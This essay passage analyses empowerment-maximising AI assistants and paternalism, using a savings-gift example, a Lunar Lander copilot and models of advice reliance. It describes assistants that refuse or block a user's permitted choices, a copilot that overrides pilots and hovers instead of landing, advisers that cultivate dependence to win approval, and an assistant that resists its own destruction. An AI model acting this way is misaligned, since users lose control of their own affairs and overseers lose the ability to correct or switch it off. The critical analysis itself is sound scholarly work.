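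Heitzig and Potham discuss a related problem, in which an assistant has a fixed number of buttons and can label each with a plan it promises to follow. The person then presses the button that best serves her goal. Ideally, the plans would together cover her possible goals as well as they can, but there are usually too many candidate plans to check them all, so Heitzig and Potham suggest an approximation. The assistant picks a few goals at random, one per button, and works out the best plan for each. It then assigns every other goal to the plan that serves it best, and improves each plan for the goals assigned to it. It repeats the last two steps until the groups of goals stop changing.

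This is a sensible way to cover many goals with few buttons, but it may serve unusual goals badly. Dozens of the woman's possible goals require some money, so a plan that keeps her savings available serves all of them fairly well. Giving everything away conflicts with nearly all of them. If buttons are scarce, a button for the gift would make one more goal attainable, while another button for spending or investing might add several.

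A "something else" button that let her type an order would largely solve this problem. She could then use the six suggestions or ignore them. Without such a button, the menu would be more restrictive than a nudge, which leaves every option available. An assistant that controlled her account and offered no way to make the gift would be overriding her choice, however many alternatives it listed.

A soft paternalist has a reason to shorten a menu because people make mistakes with long lists, but those mistakes are not a reason to leave out the particular options that people would regret or that would limit their later choices.

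### Changing what people expect of others

An assistant can also steer someone by changing what she expects other people to do, as in the example of the two neighbours and the well. Heitzig and Potham warn that their assistant might do this. They leave open whether it would be undesirable, since the assistant would do it only when it increased people's total power.

That seems too lenient. Many ordinary nudges consist of telling people what others do, such as a tax office writing to late taxpayers that most people have already paid. If the letter is true, the taxpayer learns something about her neighbours and can decide whether it matters, but if it is false, the tax office is exploiting her respect for them. An assistant could tell the woman that other donors have already met the charity's target. If that were false and led her to keep her savings, she would have been deceived into keeping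 them, even if she was later glad to have the money.

### Finishing what people were about to write

An assistant might avoid most of these problems if it left every real decision to the user and did only what she was about to do anyway. Ellis and colleagues built their programming assistant on this idea. They took solutions to 4,138 programming problems, cut each solution at a random point, and trained the assistant to continue it for as long as the text stayed predictable. An untrained copy of the assistant estimated how predictable the text was, without seeing the problem the program was meant to solve.

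Suppose the assistant has to stop before the probability of the whole continuation falls below 80%, and each successive word is 90% likely. Two words have a probability of $0.9^2=0.81$ and three have a probability of $0.9^3\approx 0.73$, so the assistant stops after two.

The 18 programmers in the user study first spent 25 minutes on a problem alone, then 15 minutes with each of two assistants, without knowing which was which. One assistant had the special training. The other was the same language model without it, and could write up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. The programmers preferred the trained assistant, though they accepted only 8.1% of suggestions even from it. They later deleted less of what they had accepted from it than from the other. They also tended to find its suggestions more relevant, but that difference could be due to chance.

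Ellis and colleagues also tested the method on 554 harder problems, with a language model playing the programmer. With Gemma 3 as the programmer and a small Llama model as the assistant, the pair solved 17.6% of the problems, compared with 7.0% under the best alternative way of training or limiting the assistant. With a larger Llama model as the programmer, the figures were 28.2% and 17.0%. These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the model playing the programmer had also written the solutions used for training, and real programmers are likely to be less predictable.

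The two tests also used very different thresholds. In the simulations, the assistant stopped when the probability of its continuation fell below about 80%. In the user study, it could continue until the probability fell to about 6%, a setting that pilot participants tended to prefer. The programmers therefore liked an assistant that sometimes went well beyond the obvious, so the study is weaker evidence for leaving decisions to the user.

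Completing predictable text might also pull people towards what is typical, though Ellis and colleagues did not test this. Suppose that 90% of programmers would write a line in the usual way and 10% would write something else. If the assistant suggests the usual line to everyone, and half of the unusual programmers accept it to save time, the usual line's share rises to 95%. The information in that choice falls from 0.47 bits to 0.29. A new model trained on the resulting programs will then predict and suggest the usual line with even more confidence.

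It seems easy to ignore the suggestions and keep typing, since the programmers in the study rejected more than nine in ten of them. The assistant also responds to what a person has already written, so a program that begins unusually may get unusual suggestions. For routine code, uniformity may even be an advantage because it makes the code easier for other people to read.

An unsuitable suggestion matters more when the text expresses a decision. If the woman starts typing "Transfer all my savings to", the assistant might add "my deposit account", because most sentences that begin this way end with one of the customer's own accounts. That is a good guess for most people but wrong for her. A strict threshold for making suggestions might stop the assistant from completing the sentence, but only if enough other people finish it differently. People with unusual plans are therefore the most likely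 to receive unsuitable suggestions.

### Advice that people come to rely on

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that an assistant that can only give advice is less able to steer people with a single message than one that sets defaults, because people can always ignore advice. Over a long relationship, he argues, this may not stay true. In his example, someone asks an assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she can't find the way on her own.

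His model has two equations. The first describes what happens next:

$$\Pr(x'\mid x,m)=(1-\varepsilon)\,T_0(x'\mid x)+\varepsilon\,D(x'\mid x,m)$$

Here $x$ is the present situation, $x'$ is the next one and $m$ is the assistant's message. The person's reliance, $\varepsilon$, is the share of the time that she follows the message. $D$ describes what happens next when she follows it, and $T_0$ describes what happens next when she does what she would have done anyway.

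The second equation describes how her reliance changes:

$$\varepsilon'=(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon+\eta(m)\,(1-\varepsilon)$$

Her reliance fades at rate $\delta$ and grows by an amount that depends on $\eta(m)$, the strength with which a message encourages dependence. If she follows 20% of the advice, nothing fades, and a flattering message has $\eta=0.1$, her reliance in the next round rises to $\varepsilon'=0.2+0.1\times 0.8=0.28$.

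Oberman then asks when an adviser would deliberately build up reliance. He assumes that the adviser maximises the user's approval and that people who rely on it more rate it more highly. In each round, it can give the most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that makes the user more dependent. In his numerical example, the second answer immediately lowers approval by 0.1 points. If the user's reliance starts at zero, that answer also raises approval by 0.01 points in every later round, and each round of delay reduces the value of those points by 5%.

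In a session of fifteen rounds, a message that builds reliance in the first round has fourteen rounds to pay off, and it earns

$$0.01\,(0.95+0.95^2+\dots+0.95^{14})\approx 0.097$$

This total is less than the 0.1 given up, so the best strategy is always to give the most helpful answer. With a sixteenth round, the total rises to about 0.102, and the best strategy starts with a message that builds reliance.

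The switch has little effect in a sixteen-round session, because the adviser would send only one such message and the user's reliance would rise to just 1%. The danger comes with much longer relationships. By Oberman's formula, if the relationship never ended and reliance never faded, the adviser in this example would spend the first 64 rounds building reliance and stop when the user followed about 47% of its advice. If each round of delay meant a loss of only 1%, it would continue until she followed about 90%.

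### Which safeguards limit reliance?

A developer might check before launch that users rarely follow an assistant's advice blindly. Oberman proves that this check can't guarantee much, because the assistant's later messages can make users more reliant on it. Checking messages one at a time doesn't help either, because a message can flatter the user while recommending what she was already going to do, which builds reliance without visibly changing her behaviour.

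He finds two safeguards that do more. One is a cap on reliance that the conversation can't change. It limits how much control a person can lose from then on, but the adviser still has a reason to increase her reliance up to the cap. The general guarantee is also weak. If each round of delay reduces value by 5%, it rules out a total loss only if the cap is below 5%.

The other safeguard is to keep relationships short by wiping the assistant's memory. In Oberman's example, a reset after every fifteen rounds removes the reason to build reliance. But this result assumes that the user's reliance also returns to zero, and a user who has learned to trust the assistant will probably still trust it after a reset. Oberman acknowledges that a trusting user can remain under heavy influence despite the resets.

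Neither safeguard reverses the effects of advice someone has already followed. If she has locked her money away for twenty years on an assistant's advice, a later cap on her reliance won't release it. Both safeguards also have drawbacks, since a cap limits good advice as well as bad, and many people want an assistant that remembers them.

Oberman calls his account of reliance a caricature. It uses a single number for reliance, although people may trust an assistant about spelling and ignore its advice about money. The person in the model either obeys a message or ignores it, so she can't learn from it. A real driver might infer from a suggested detour that there is traffic ahead, then choose a third route. The model also leaves out changes in what people want and the loss of skills they no longer practise.

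The adviser in the model maximises approval, so the result doesn't show that an empowerment maximiser would do the same. But an empowerment maximiser could also make people dependent. Goal-based power includes what a person can achieve with the assistant's help, so it can rise while her ability to manage alone declines. Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and suggest making the assistant plan as if it might break down, or even turn against people, at any time. It would then have a reason to teach someone the route as well as direct her along it. The strength of that reason would depend on the probability of breakdown the developer told it to assume.

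### What people do with advice from AI

*Who's in Charge?* (January 2026) offers some evidence on how people rely on assistants in practice. It used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 by whether they could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that weren't really their own, or to actions that didn't fit their values.

Severe cases were rare. The most common was a severe risk of false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would still include about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software.

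In many of the conversations about relationships, users asked what to say to a partner or relative, and Claude wrote the complete message, sometimes with instructions on when to send it. About one conversation in 5,500 showed signs that a user had acted on such help in a way that didn't fit their values. Some said that they had immediately regretted a message or that "it wasn't me". The true rate is probably higher, since people who regret a message may never tell the assistant.

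Users rated potentially disempowering conversations more highly, which fits Oberman's assumption that dependence earns approval. His other assumption, that following advice today makes people rely on it more tomorrow, is largely untested because the researchers analysed each conversation separately and couldn't follow individual users. When people handed over decisions within a conversation, this more often stayed stable than escalated. Moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users had rated, but the kinds of people who gave ratings may also have changed.

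Most of these users asked for direction, with questions such as "what should I do". If someone freely asks an assistant to write a difficult message, writing it doesn't interfere with her choice, and refusing in order to protect her independence might be more paternalistic. Adults can delegate decisions to an assistant just as they do to lawyers and travel agents. Delegation is harder to defend when the assistant has encouraged it to win approval, or when the user is too distressed to judge what she is handing over. The study found that signs of actual harm were more common among vulnerable users and among those who treated the assistant as an authority.

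### Nudging millions of people at once

When one assistant advises millions of people, small pushes in the same direction can also change a society. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) argues that nudging on this scale would erode people's autonomy, by which he means ownership of their judgements. He agrees that people will need help with an increasingly complicated world, but worries that they will get "autocomplete for life", in which an assistant frames nearly every choice and they gradually stop setting their own priorities.

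One of his arguments is that nudging can limit what people learn. When most employees had final-salary pensions, they could sensibly accept what their employer gave them without much thought. That habit became risky when pensions changed and people had to plan for themselves. Automatic enrolment may be good for employees today, but it gives them less practice for the next change. A nudge also depends on its designer's view of how the world works, and if everyone follows it, fewer people try the alternatives that might show the designer was wrong.

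He also thinks that people partly discover what they value by making decisions. An assistant that helped with every decision could influence the standards its users judge its help by, and whether they want to keep using it.

Sunstein has suggested that AI could improve nudges by fitting them to each person. This would address a problem found in one study, where warning labels on sugary drinks had little effect on people with poor self-control and more effect on people who didn't need them. Koralus replies that personalised nudges are harder to hold to account. Everyone can see a label on a bottle and argue about it, but if each person sees a different message, nobody else knows what that person was shown. He also doubts that many people would buy an assistant that showed them unpleasant warnings, so he expects such nudges to come from whoever controls the system.

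Defenders of nudging usually reply that influence is unavoidable. Koralus answers that many choices come out roughly the same however they are presented, and that a government can leave some things undesigned, as old cities grew without a planner. This answer is reasonable for governments and their citizens but less convincing for AI assistants, because someone has designed all of an assistant's behaviour, and if a user asks for restaurants, the assistant has to mention one of them first.

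To show that framing can be avoided, he points out that framing effects that make much difference are hard to find, citing Maier and colleagues. This is in some tension with his concern about AI-scale nudging, because nudges that weak should be less of a threat to autonomy. He could reply that small effects add up. A nudge no stronger than the American nudge units' average would still change what 14,000 people in every million did, and an assistant could repeat it in thousands of different decisions. But the effects may not add up this way, since people may learn to ignore an assistant that is always pushing them.

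His concern about a single view of the world applies to empowerment maximisers even if each nudge is weak. Suppose an assistant slightly favours keeping options open whenever a user considers a large gift, a marriage or a religious vow. Each user could easily ignore the nudge. But all the nudges would go the same way, and society might end up with fewer people who had made such commitments and could tell others what it was like.

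Koralus prefers assistants that help people think by asking open questions, as in a Socratic dialogue. Such an assistant might ask the woman with the savings what she hopes the gift will achieve, and let her decide what follows from her answer. Questions can steer people too, especially if the assistant asks about the dangers of giving but not the reasons for it. But she can see a question and object to it, which is harder with an option the assistant left off the menu.

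## Overriding a person's choice

An assistant overrides a user when she has made a choice and it prevents that choice or acts against it. If it only asks questions, the decision is still hers. An assistant that maximises empowerment has a reason to override whenever a choice would leave someone with fewer options. In one of the earliest experiments with such assistants, a copilot prevented its pilot from landing.

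### Declining, withholding, blocking and acting against

Suppose the woman has confirmed that she wants to give away all her savings, and the assistant still does not make the transfer. It might decline, leaving her to do it herself. It might withhold the means, such as a password she needs. It might block the gift by freezing the account or cancelling a transfer she has made. Or it might act against her by moving the money into a trust she can't open or falsely telling her that it has sent the money.

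Blocking the gift and acting against her are clearly interference, because both stop her from doing something she could otherwise do with her own money. Declining to help is harder to classify, since a neighbour who won't drive her to the bank hasn't stopped her from going.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition covers omissions as well as acts, so an assistant can be paternalistic by declining the woman's request, but only if this interferes with her liberty or autonomy. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a father who doubts that his daughter can handle money leaves her share to a sibling, who is to use it in her interests. He doesn't seem to interfere with his daughter's liberty, since she had no legal claim to the inheritance. An assistant that withholds the woman's password can't use this defence, because the savings already belong to her.

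Whether a refusal is paternalistic also depends on its motive. A bank clerk may refuse to handle a customer's gift because he thinks the charity is corrupt. This isn't paternalistic, because he isn't acting for her good. An empowerment maximiser would refuse only because of what the gift would do to her options.

An assistant that declines a person's request may fail to fully respect her even when it doesn't interfere with her choice. Koltonski (2016), in *A Good Friend Will Help You Move a Body*, argues that when close friends reasonably disagree, one of them must sometimes act on the other's judgement instead of his own. The argument seems at least as strong for an assistant she set up to carry out her instructions, even though it isn't a close friend.

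Refusing to make a decision for someone can leave them with more control. Sturgeon and colleagues gave credit in one test to models that declined to make a major life decision for the user. Models declined so consistently in early trials that the researchers added reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress. However, refusing to carry out a decision the user has already made may take the choice away from them.

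### When the assistant is someone's main way of acting

Whether the assistant's refusal takes the choice away depends on what else she can do. If she can make the transfer on the bank's website in two minutes, the refusal only delays the gift briefly. If she is paralysed and does all her banking by voice through the assistant, the refusal stops the gift as effectively as a frozen account would.

Many people will fall somewhere in between. A woman who has used an assistant for five years may have lost her login details and never learned how the new website works. She let this happen because she expected the assistant to follow her orders. It seems right to count declining an order as interference when the assistant has replaced a person's other ways of acting and she can't easily get them back.

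An assistant that refuses to transfer the woman's money interferes with her in a way that a surgeon who declines to operate doesn't interfere with a patient, even if he is the only surgeon for miles. The surgeon has a say in how he uses his own labour, but the woman is asking to use her own money, and the assistant is closer to an artificial hand than to a surgeon. If the assistant won't make the transfer, it could at least give her the login details and show her how to make it, so that its refusal doesn't stop her.

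Goal-based power depends on what she can attain given how the assistant behaves, so it doesn't capture any of these distinctions. Declining and blocking get the same score if both prevent the gift, and declining doesn't lower the score if she can easily make the gift herself. This is a reasonable way to measure the effect of a refusal, but it doesn't show whether the assistant failed to help her or stopped her.

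### Blocks on a grid

The 2020 experiments by Du and colleagues include both kinds of situation. In the grid world with the heavy blocks, the simulated person can still walk on her own, but either two blocks trap her in a corner or four surround her in the centre. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if she hadn't reached her goal after 1,000 steps.

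The assistant estimated her empowerment by sampling 1,000 random sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of different arrangements they led to. An approximation that needed less computation measured how widely the end points were spread. The table shows how often she arrived and the average number of steps she took when she did.

| Assistant | Trapped in a corner | Trapped in the centre |
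|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |
| Infers it from two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers it from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers it, with every square a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |
| Maximises the cheaper approximation | 99%, 8.79 steps | 100%, 6.71 steps |

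Inferring goals failed much less often in the corner, probably because there were only two blocks to misplace. A block on the square the person wanted stopped her just as a deliberate veto would have, even though the assistant was trying to help. Du and colleagues point out that switching to empowerment at that moment would have freed her, since moving the block away gives her more places to go.

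This is good evidence that an empowerment maximiser is less likely to block someone by mistake. But the experiment couldn't show how such an assistant treats someone whose goal would permanently reduce her options, because a person on this grid can walk away from any square she reaches.

### The copilot that wouldn't land

The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a video game in which a player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. A software copilot shared the controls, and the player could act only through it. The copilot wasn't given the flags' location, but it stored the player's last 20 inputs.

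Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) proposed the design in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their copilot estimates the value of each possible action, discards those below a threshold, and takes the remaining action closest to what the player pressed. Reddy and colleagues didn't want it to take the best action every time, because people steer by watching the effects of what they do, and their input gets worse if a machine keeps ignoring it. Users can adjust the threshold to set how readily the copilot overrides them.

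Du and colleagues added a bonus for empowerment to the copilot's reward:

$$R=R_{\text{original}}+c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

The original reward is mainly for landing in the right place. $\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$ is the approximation of empowerment that takes less compute. The copilot computed it by trying 10 random sequences of thruster bursts and measuring how far apart the lander's final positions were. The weight $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets how much this approximation counts.

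The first tests paired the copilots with simulated pilots. One pilot, which took a wrong action 30% of the time, landed successfully in 11.6% of attempts on its own, 8.5% with an ordinary copilot and 30.7% with a copilot that had the bonus. The bonus helped three of the four types of simulated pilot and made almost no difference to the fourth, which kept repeating its last action.

Twenty people then practised alone for 25 rounds before playing 50 rounds with each copilot. The researchers varied the order of the copilots to rule out learning effects, and didn't tell players how they differed. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the empowerment bonus and 17% without it.

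The players also rated each copilot from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement | With the bonus | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| I had sufficient control over the lander | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| The copilot often overrode useful controls | 4.5 | 5.35 |
| The copilot provided too much assistance | 3.15 | 3.95 |
| The copilot made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 |

Only the last difference remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions. So the study shows that the bonus helped people land, but not that it gave them a greater sense of control. Players leaned slightly towards agreeing that the better copilot overrode useful controls. Their comments suggest this was because it weakened their control over moving left and right, though it kept the lander steadier. Most of them seem to have accepted this trade-off, since the most common answer to whether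 they preferred this copilot was 7, though the average was only 4.9.

These results depended on a very small weight, $c_{\text{emp}}$. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results at 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, and could prevent landing.

Du and colleagues attribute this to giving stability too much priority. Their measure of empowerment suggests a more basic reason, which is that landing removes the player's options. In the air, different thruster bursts take the lander to many different places, but once it lands, the round is over and the player's key presses have no effect.

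The weight given to spread, $c_{\text{emp}}$, can decide whether the copilot lands. Suppose, for illustration, that a landing earns 100 points, each moment in the air scores 5 more for spread than a moment on the ground, and a round lasts up to 1,000 moments. Ignoring discounting and any penalty for running out of time, hovering throughout earns $5{,}000\,c_{\text{emp}}$ points. That is 5 points at a weight of 0.001, so the copilot lands, but 500 points at a weight of 0.1, so it stays up.

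The rule that kept the copilot close to the player's input would do little to protect the player's choice here. It discards actions with low estimated values, and a heavily weighted bonus lowers the value of any action that brings the lander closer to the ground. The copilot would then treat a deliberate descent as a mistake.

Choosing a better weight solved the problem in the game because the researchers knew that every player wanted to land. An assistant with access to a bank account doesn't know whether its user wants to keep their money or part with it. If its developer sets the weight to suit people who want to keep their money, the assistant may stop the few who don't from parting with theirs.

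Later work changed the measure but did not remove this incentive. The assistant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* adds up effective empowerment over time, so it still gains by steering people towards states where their actions will matter later. The proof that this helps people assumes that they can eventually reach every state, which is no longer true for the woman once she has made the gift.

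### The savings in bits

Some made-up figures show the same conflict in the savings case. Suppose that while she has the savings, 16 plans are open to her, such as buying a flat or retraining as a nurse, and that one of them needs no money. Making the gift is a seventeenth goal. After the gift, two goals remain within reach: the gift, which she has already made, and the plan that needs no money. If she can attain each available goal for certain, her goal-based power is the base-2 logarithm of the number of available goals.

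| Situation | Goals within reach | Power |
|---|---|---|
| She has the savings, and the assistant would make the gift | 17 | 4.09 bits |
| She has the savings, and the assistant will never make the gift | 16 | 4 bits |
| She has made the gift | 2 | 1 bit |

If the assistant always refuses, she loses one goal among 17, which reduces her empowerment by $\log_2 17-\log_2 16\approx 0.09$ bits. If it obeys, she has 3 bits less from then on than if it had refused. The loss from obeying is therefore more than thirty times the loss from refusing, and the fact that the gift is the one thing she wants to do doesn't change this result.

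### Will the assistant eventually obey?

Heitzig and Potham claim that their assistant will eventually obey, and their claim depends on the value of the goal behind the order. In the illustration, that goal is worth 0.09 bits, so the claim holds only if something stops the 3 bits from outweighing it.

Their confirmation game does this by assumption. The game ends when the assistant obeys. The assistant commits itself before the order comes, and it is perfectly impatient, valuing only the person's power at that point. Under these assumptions, she has 4.09 bits of power if the assistant promises to obey and 4 if it promises to refuse, so it promises to obey.

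Without the binding promise, the assistant's impatience no longer helps her. Heitzig and Potham's assistant scores each action by the state it leads to. Once she has given the order, making the gift leads to a state with 1 bit, and waiting leads to one with at least 4. Even a perfectly impatient assistant would therefore tend to wait, and would face the same comparison at the next step.

The assistant might still obey by chance, because it only tends towards actions with higher scores. The parameter $\beta_r$ sets how strong this tendency is. If the other parameters are 1 and the assistant is perfectly impatient, the odds against obeying at any step are about $8^{\beta_r}$ to 1. With $\beta_r=1$, it would obey after about nine steps on average. With $\beta_r=5$ and one step a day, she would wait about 90 years on average. Such obedience hardly respects her decision, since it comes from the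 same randomness that makes the assistant take other low-scoring actions.

A binding promise without impatience isn't enough either. For one person, and with the remaining parameters at 1, Heitzig and Potham's formula for long-term power amounts to adding up, over time, 1 divided by the number of goals within reach. The assistant tries to keep this total small. Each later step counts for $\gamma_r$ times as much as the one before. If the assistant promises to refuse, the total is

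$$V_{\text{refuse}}=\frac{1/16}{1-\gamma_r}$$

Suppose that at each step she is equally likely to pursue any of the 17 goals and that only the gift uses up her savings. If the assistant promises to obey, the total satisfies

$$V_{\text{obey}}=\frac{1}{17}+\gamma_r\left[\frac{1}{17}\cdot\frac{1/2}{1-\gamma_r}+\frac{16}{17}\,V_{\text{obey}}\right]$$

The first term is for the present step. The bracket covers the 1 in 17 chance that she makes the gift and has two goals from then on, and the 16 in 17 chance that nothing changes. Solving for $V_{\text{obey}}$ shows that it is smaller than $V_{\text{refuse}}$ only if

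$$\gamma_r<\frac{2}{16}=\frac{1}{8}$$

The fraction is the number of goals left after the gift divided by the number open to her if the assistant always refuses. So this assistant promises to obey only if it gives each step less than an eighth of the weight of the step before. An assistant that discounts the future that steeply would barely protect her future options. With $\gamma_r=0.99$, which Heitzig and Potham use in one of their simulations, it would promise to carry out only orders that left her with more than 99% of her other goals.

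Their theorem about commitments doesn't change this. Under the theorem, the assistant does best by committing to the policy it would have followed anyway, which here is to refuse. She would at least know in advance that it would refuse.

The result also depends on how the developer lists the goals. If the developer split the 16 plans into 1,600 more specific ones, refusing the gift would reduce measured empowerment by less than 0.001 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list can distort the result by dividing some goals more finely than others, and they suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal instead. That removes one arbitrary choice, but the result could still favour keeping the money, because there are many more ways to have money than to have given it all away.

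Their suggestion of giving extra weight to the goals she seems to hold is a more promising change. Suppose the gift has weight $w$ and the 16 plans share the rest equally. The goals within reach then have a total weight of $w+(1-w)/16$ if the assistant obeys and $1-w$ if it refuses. Obeying gives the higher total once $w$ exceeds 15/31, or about 48%. So the assistant would obey if it became fairly confident that she wanted to make the gift and would go on wanting to have made it. But it would then be relying on the kind of inference that empowerment was meant to avoid.

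Eventual obedience therefore results from how Heitzig and Potham set up their game, not from measuring power by goals. They also consider a design in which the assistant pursues its user's goals but may not do anything that reduces human power in the long run. If only the user's power counted, that rule would forbid the gift.

### Dangerous options and the off switch

Heitzig and Potham predict that an assistant concerned with people's later power would also withhold the means of self-harm. Having such means increases a person's power now, but using them could destroy far more power later. They expect the assistant to provide them only if it believes the person will almost certainly not use them. They present this as a hypothesis and don't prove it.

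In a crisis, most people would want an assistant to behave this way. A soft paternalist would usually agree, because people in acute distress may not be choosing voluntarily and the harm can be irreversible. But the assistant would base its decision on how likely someone is to use the means, not on whether her choice is voluntary. The same reasoning could extend to dangerous sports, making ropes harder to get for a keen mountaineer than for someone who would never use them. Applied to the savings, it would take the transfer button away from the woman because she would press it, while giving one to people who never would.

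She could respond by switching the assistant off. Heitzig and Potham expect that their assistant will usually accept a pause, unless people would pause it too often or lose too much without its help. They expect that it will generally prevent its own destruction, because people would lose its help for good. This resistance makes the problem of overriding considerably worse, because someone who can dismiss her assistant can escape a bad refusal, much as an employee can opt out of a pension plan. If the assistant counts people's reliance on it as a reason to stay, those who depend on it most will find it hardest to dismiss.

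### Overriding one person for the sake of others

If the woman owed the money to her landlord, an assistant that refused to give it away might be protecting the landlord. Refusing for his sake isn't paternalism, and an argument about her own good can neither justify it nor rule it out. Motives are often mixed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether an act must be done solely for a person's good to count as paternalistic. An assistant that refuses for both reasons should at least tell her both, because paying the landlord first might resolve the concern about him but not the concern about her.

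An assistant can also reduce other people's options without aiming to, though this isn't paternalism because the assistant isn't acting for their good. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) tested this in 400 random layouts of a small grid shared by a user, a bystander and an assistant that served only the user. Depending on the assistant's abilities and objective, the bystander had less influence than with a randomly acting assistant in 27% to 96% of layouts. Some assistants stood on the bystander's goal, and others left the bystander trapped in a corner because freeing them did nothing for the user. The rate was 96% for an assistant that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time, but only 27% for one with the same ability that maximised the user's empowerment. The researchers think this is because the empowerment maximiser already modelled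 the bystander as moving at random, so it had less reason to freeze them. Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective mostly solved the problem but reduced the user's rewards.

Heitzig and Potham's full objective covers everyone and gives the most weight to people with the least power, which could reverse the assistant's decision about the savings. Suppose the gift would reduce the woman's power from 4 bits to 1 but raise that of eight poor people from 1 bit to 2. With the parameters at 1, the total that the assistant tries to keep small falls from $\frac{1}{16}+\frac{8}{2}\approx 4.06$ to $\frac{1}{2}+\frac{8}{4}=2.5$. The assistant would now favour the gift, and would favour it just as much if she had never ordered it. It could therefore have a reason to give away the savings of someone who wanted to keep them.

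### When people think an assistant oversteps

Mihale-Wilson (2025), in *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, asked 305 people about 23 everyday situations in which an AI assistant took more or less initiative. They broadly accepted what she calls soft paternalism but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own. She uses "soft" to describe how much initiative the assistant takes, not whether the person's choice is voluntary, so the study doesn't show that people accept Feinberg's view.

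In Mihale-Wilson's *From Whether to How Much* (2025), 272 people most often chose to delegate tasks only in part. People seem to set similar limits when a human, rather than an AI, intervenes. In an experiment described in NHH's *VoxEu Column on Paternalistic Preferences*, over 85% of participants gave information to someone facing a risky choice, but only about a third removed the risky option. Accepting an assistant's help with everyday tasks is also very different from letting it veto what someone does with their life savings.

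Participants in the 305-person study did not always think that an assistant acting on its own reduced their autonomy, even when they objected to it. Their resistance may have come from something else, such as a fear of mistakes. *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* also raises the worry that people may not notice when an opaque system restricts them, and so may not push back. For example, the woman would probably complain quickly if the assistant froze her account, but she might not object if it falsely told her that the charity had received her money.

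## Can future agency justify interference?

A developer whose assistant had frozen the woman's account would probably defend it by pointing to her future. She has lost one choice today, but she has kept many others for later. The defence has four premises:

1. The woman's future agency, meaning her later ability to choose and to act on her choices, matters.
2. Stopping the gift leaves her with more future agency on balance.
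3. This gain can outweigh the liberty she loses now.
4. The assistant is entitled to make that trade for her.

If her choice isn't voluntary enough, a soft paternalist can stop it without this argument. The developer needs it for the harder case, in which she knows what she is doing and nobody is pressuring her.

### Three meanings of future agency

"Future agency" could mean at least three things. The woman might later approve of what the assistant did. She might have more options. Or she might still be able to choose at all, which she couldn't do if she were dead or a slave. These often go together, so people easily confuse them, but in some cases not all three are true.

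| What someone stops her from doing | Would she later approve of the interference? | Would she have more options? | Would she otherwise lose the ability to choose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling herself into slavery | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Killing herself in a passing crisis | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Taking a highly addictive drug | Probably | Yes | Partly |
| Taking a lifelong religious vow | Hard to say | Yes | No |
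| Having a child | Hard to say | In most ways | No |
| Giving away all her savings | Hard to say | Yes | No |

The answers are rough, but the gift is clearly more like the vow than like slavery. Unless it leaves the woman too poor to afford food or shelter, she will be as able to make decisions afterwards as she was before. She does lose options, which an empowerment maximiser protects.

### Mill's exception for slavery

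Mill made one exception to his rule against interfering with adults for their own good. He thought the law was right not to enforce a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery. "It is not freedom," he wrote, "to be allowed to alienate his freedom." The reason for leaving people alone is respect for their liberty, and a man who sells himself uses his liberty to give up all later use of it.

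The philosopher Gerald Dworkin drew a general principle from this exception in his essay *Paternalism*. He thought Mill's reasoning was partly wrong, since a man who freely agrees to become a slave may be correct that the deal serves his interests. Dworkin's main objection to the contract was that it destroys the man's liberty to make later choices. He concluded that interfering with someone for her own good is acceptable only if it protects "a wider range of freedom" for her. He called this principle very narrow and left open how far it could be extended.

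Mill refuses to enforce the slavery contract because the slave could no longer decide anything for himself. That reason doesn't apply to the woman in the savings case, who could take a job the day after the gift, move to another town or start saving again. Dworkin's principle might apply to her, however, if "a wider range of freedom" simply means more options.

Another passage from Mill, which Dworkin also quotes, seems closer to her case. In his work on political economy, he doubted that people are the best judges of their own interests when they "decide irrevocably now" what will be best for them in the distant future, because they haven't yet experienced the result and can't reverse the decision if experience changes their minds. But Mill was writing about people who try to promote their own interests and may misjudge them. The woman could agree that she will be worse off and still want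 the charity to have the money.

The legal scholar Donald Regan took the idea of protecting later freedom further, suggesting that a small restriction now might be justified if it gave a person more freedom over time. Suppose that a motorcyclist loses 1 unit of freedom a year for 40 years by wearing a helmet, and would lose 50 units a year for 30 years from a serious head injury. If the helmet lowers her risk of that injury by 5 percentage points, it saves an expected $0.05\times 50\times 30=75$ units and takes away 40, so someone who wanted to maximise her freedom would make her wear it. If it lowers the risk by only 1 percentage point, it saves an expected 15 units, so that person would let her ride without it.

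An empowerment maximiser makes much the same calculation when it adds up a person's options over time, and both calculations have the same weakness. The result depends on how many units a helmet or a head injury is worth, and nobody knows those numbers. In *Paternalism, Freedom, Identity, and Commitment*, a revised version of his original essay, Regan (1983) admits that he reached no general conclusions in which he had much confidence.

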